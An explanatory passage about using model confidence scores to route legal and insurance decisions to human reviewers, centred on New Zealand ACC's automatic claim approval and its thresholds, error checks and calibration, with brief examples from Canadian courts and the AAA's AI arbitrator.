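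No court appears to have published results from using a model's confidence to decide which cases go to a human judge. The Action Committee's *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*, current to February 2026, describes the closest example among Canadian courts, a tool that British Columbia's courts service is trying out to read responses to civil claims. If the reading is accurate enough, the system files and stamps the form. Otherwise, it marks the doubtful parts for a clerk. The threshold applies to whether the software has read the form correctly, which has little to do with who should win the case. The repository also cites national guidelines under which judges can never delegate their power to decide.

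The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that the parties are willing to have decided on documents alone. The system summarises the claims, analyses the evidence and drafts an award. According to the AAA, a human arbitrator then reviews every draft and issues the award, so there is no threshold for review and no case skips it. AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. These are the provider's own figures, but they suggest that much of the saving may come from faster drafting, even when humans review every case.

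### Routing by score at an accident insurer

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public insurer for accidental injuries, has routed claims by a probability score since September 2018. Its system uses statistical models rather than a language model, but it likewise determines whether a machine or a person decides a claim.

ACC (2018) describes a main model that estimates the probability that the insurer will accept a claim. The injury diagnosis counts for far more than everything else, but the model also considers factors such as the delay in filing and certain words in the description of the accident. The designers built it from 12 million past claims and left out gender and ethnicity. A claim that scores above the threshold is accepted immediately. One that scores just below it is also accepted if a second model rates it as simple and cheap. The system can't decline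 a claim, so it sends all others to staff, along with any claim that has several diagnoses if one of them scores too low.

This last rule makes the problem much simpler. Staff were already accepting about 96% of claims, the machine can err only in the claimant's favour, and ACC can reconsider an approval later. Under the cost rule, a wrong approval therefore has a low cost, so the threshold can be low.

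ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022) includes an internal review of the first year of automatic claim approval. ACC began with cautious thresholds that let the system accept 70% of ordinary claims, which left staff with so many that their performance suffered. Because the automatic decisions had been accurate, ACC lowered the thresholds after four weeks and again in early 2019, until the system accepted 90%. Staff still handled specialist claims, such as those for injuries from medical treatment. The system approved 1.18 million claims in the first year.

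Staff checked about 650 of the machine's approvals each week. Out of 37,000 checked, they found seven (0.02%) that the insurer should have declined. At that rate, about 220 of the 1.18 million approvals would be wrong. The true rate may be lower, because a later staff procedure, ACC's *Complete cover decision QA check*, selects claims that score just above the threshold, where errors are most likely. It may also be higher, because the checkers know that the machine has approved the claim and look only at the information entered when it arrived, and because an error counts only if a second team then declines the claim.

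The review also suggests that referral meant a long wait for claimants. The share of simple claims approved within an hour rose from under 20% to 65%, yet the average time fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5, so the remaining 35% must have waited roughly 35 hours on average. Before the change, claims that took more than an hour waited at most about 17.5 hours on average. Part of the increase must come from the change in the mix of claims, since those left over were less straightforward. The figures can't show whether the same claim would have waited longer under the new system.

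ACC has safeguards against the changes that undermine conformal guarantees. The model gives very rare diagnoses a large negative score, so a person always sees those claims. ACC also tracks the errors found in every 20,000 checked claims and planned to rebuild the models if the count exceeded 30. The highest count in the first year was five. These checks would catch a slow rise in wrong approvals, but they don't cover valid claims that the system needlessly sends to staff.

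ACC's *How we assess claims* defines the score as the probability that a person assessing the claim would accept it, which is narrower than the probability that the claim is valid. If staff had wrongly accepted a certain kind of injury for years, the model would learn to do the same, and staff with the same habit would not count it as an error when checking. The designers also trained the models on a sample in which 15% of claims were declined, compared with 4% in reality, so that the models would learn what a declined claim looks like. Without a correction, training on such a sample makes the scores too low, and a claim with a score of 0.90 would have about a 97% chance of acceptance. This does little harm at ACC, which adjusts its thresholds based on workload and errors, but an agency that put the raw score into the cost rule would refer far more claims than it needed to.
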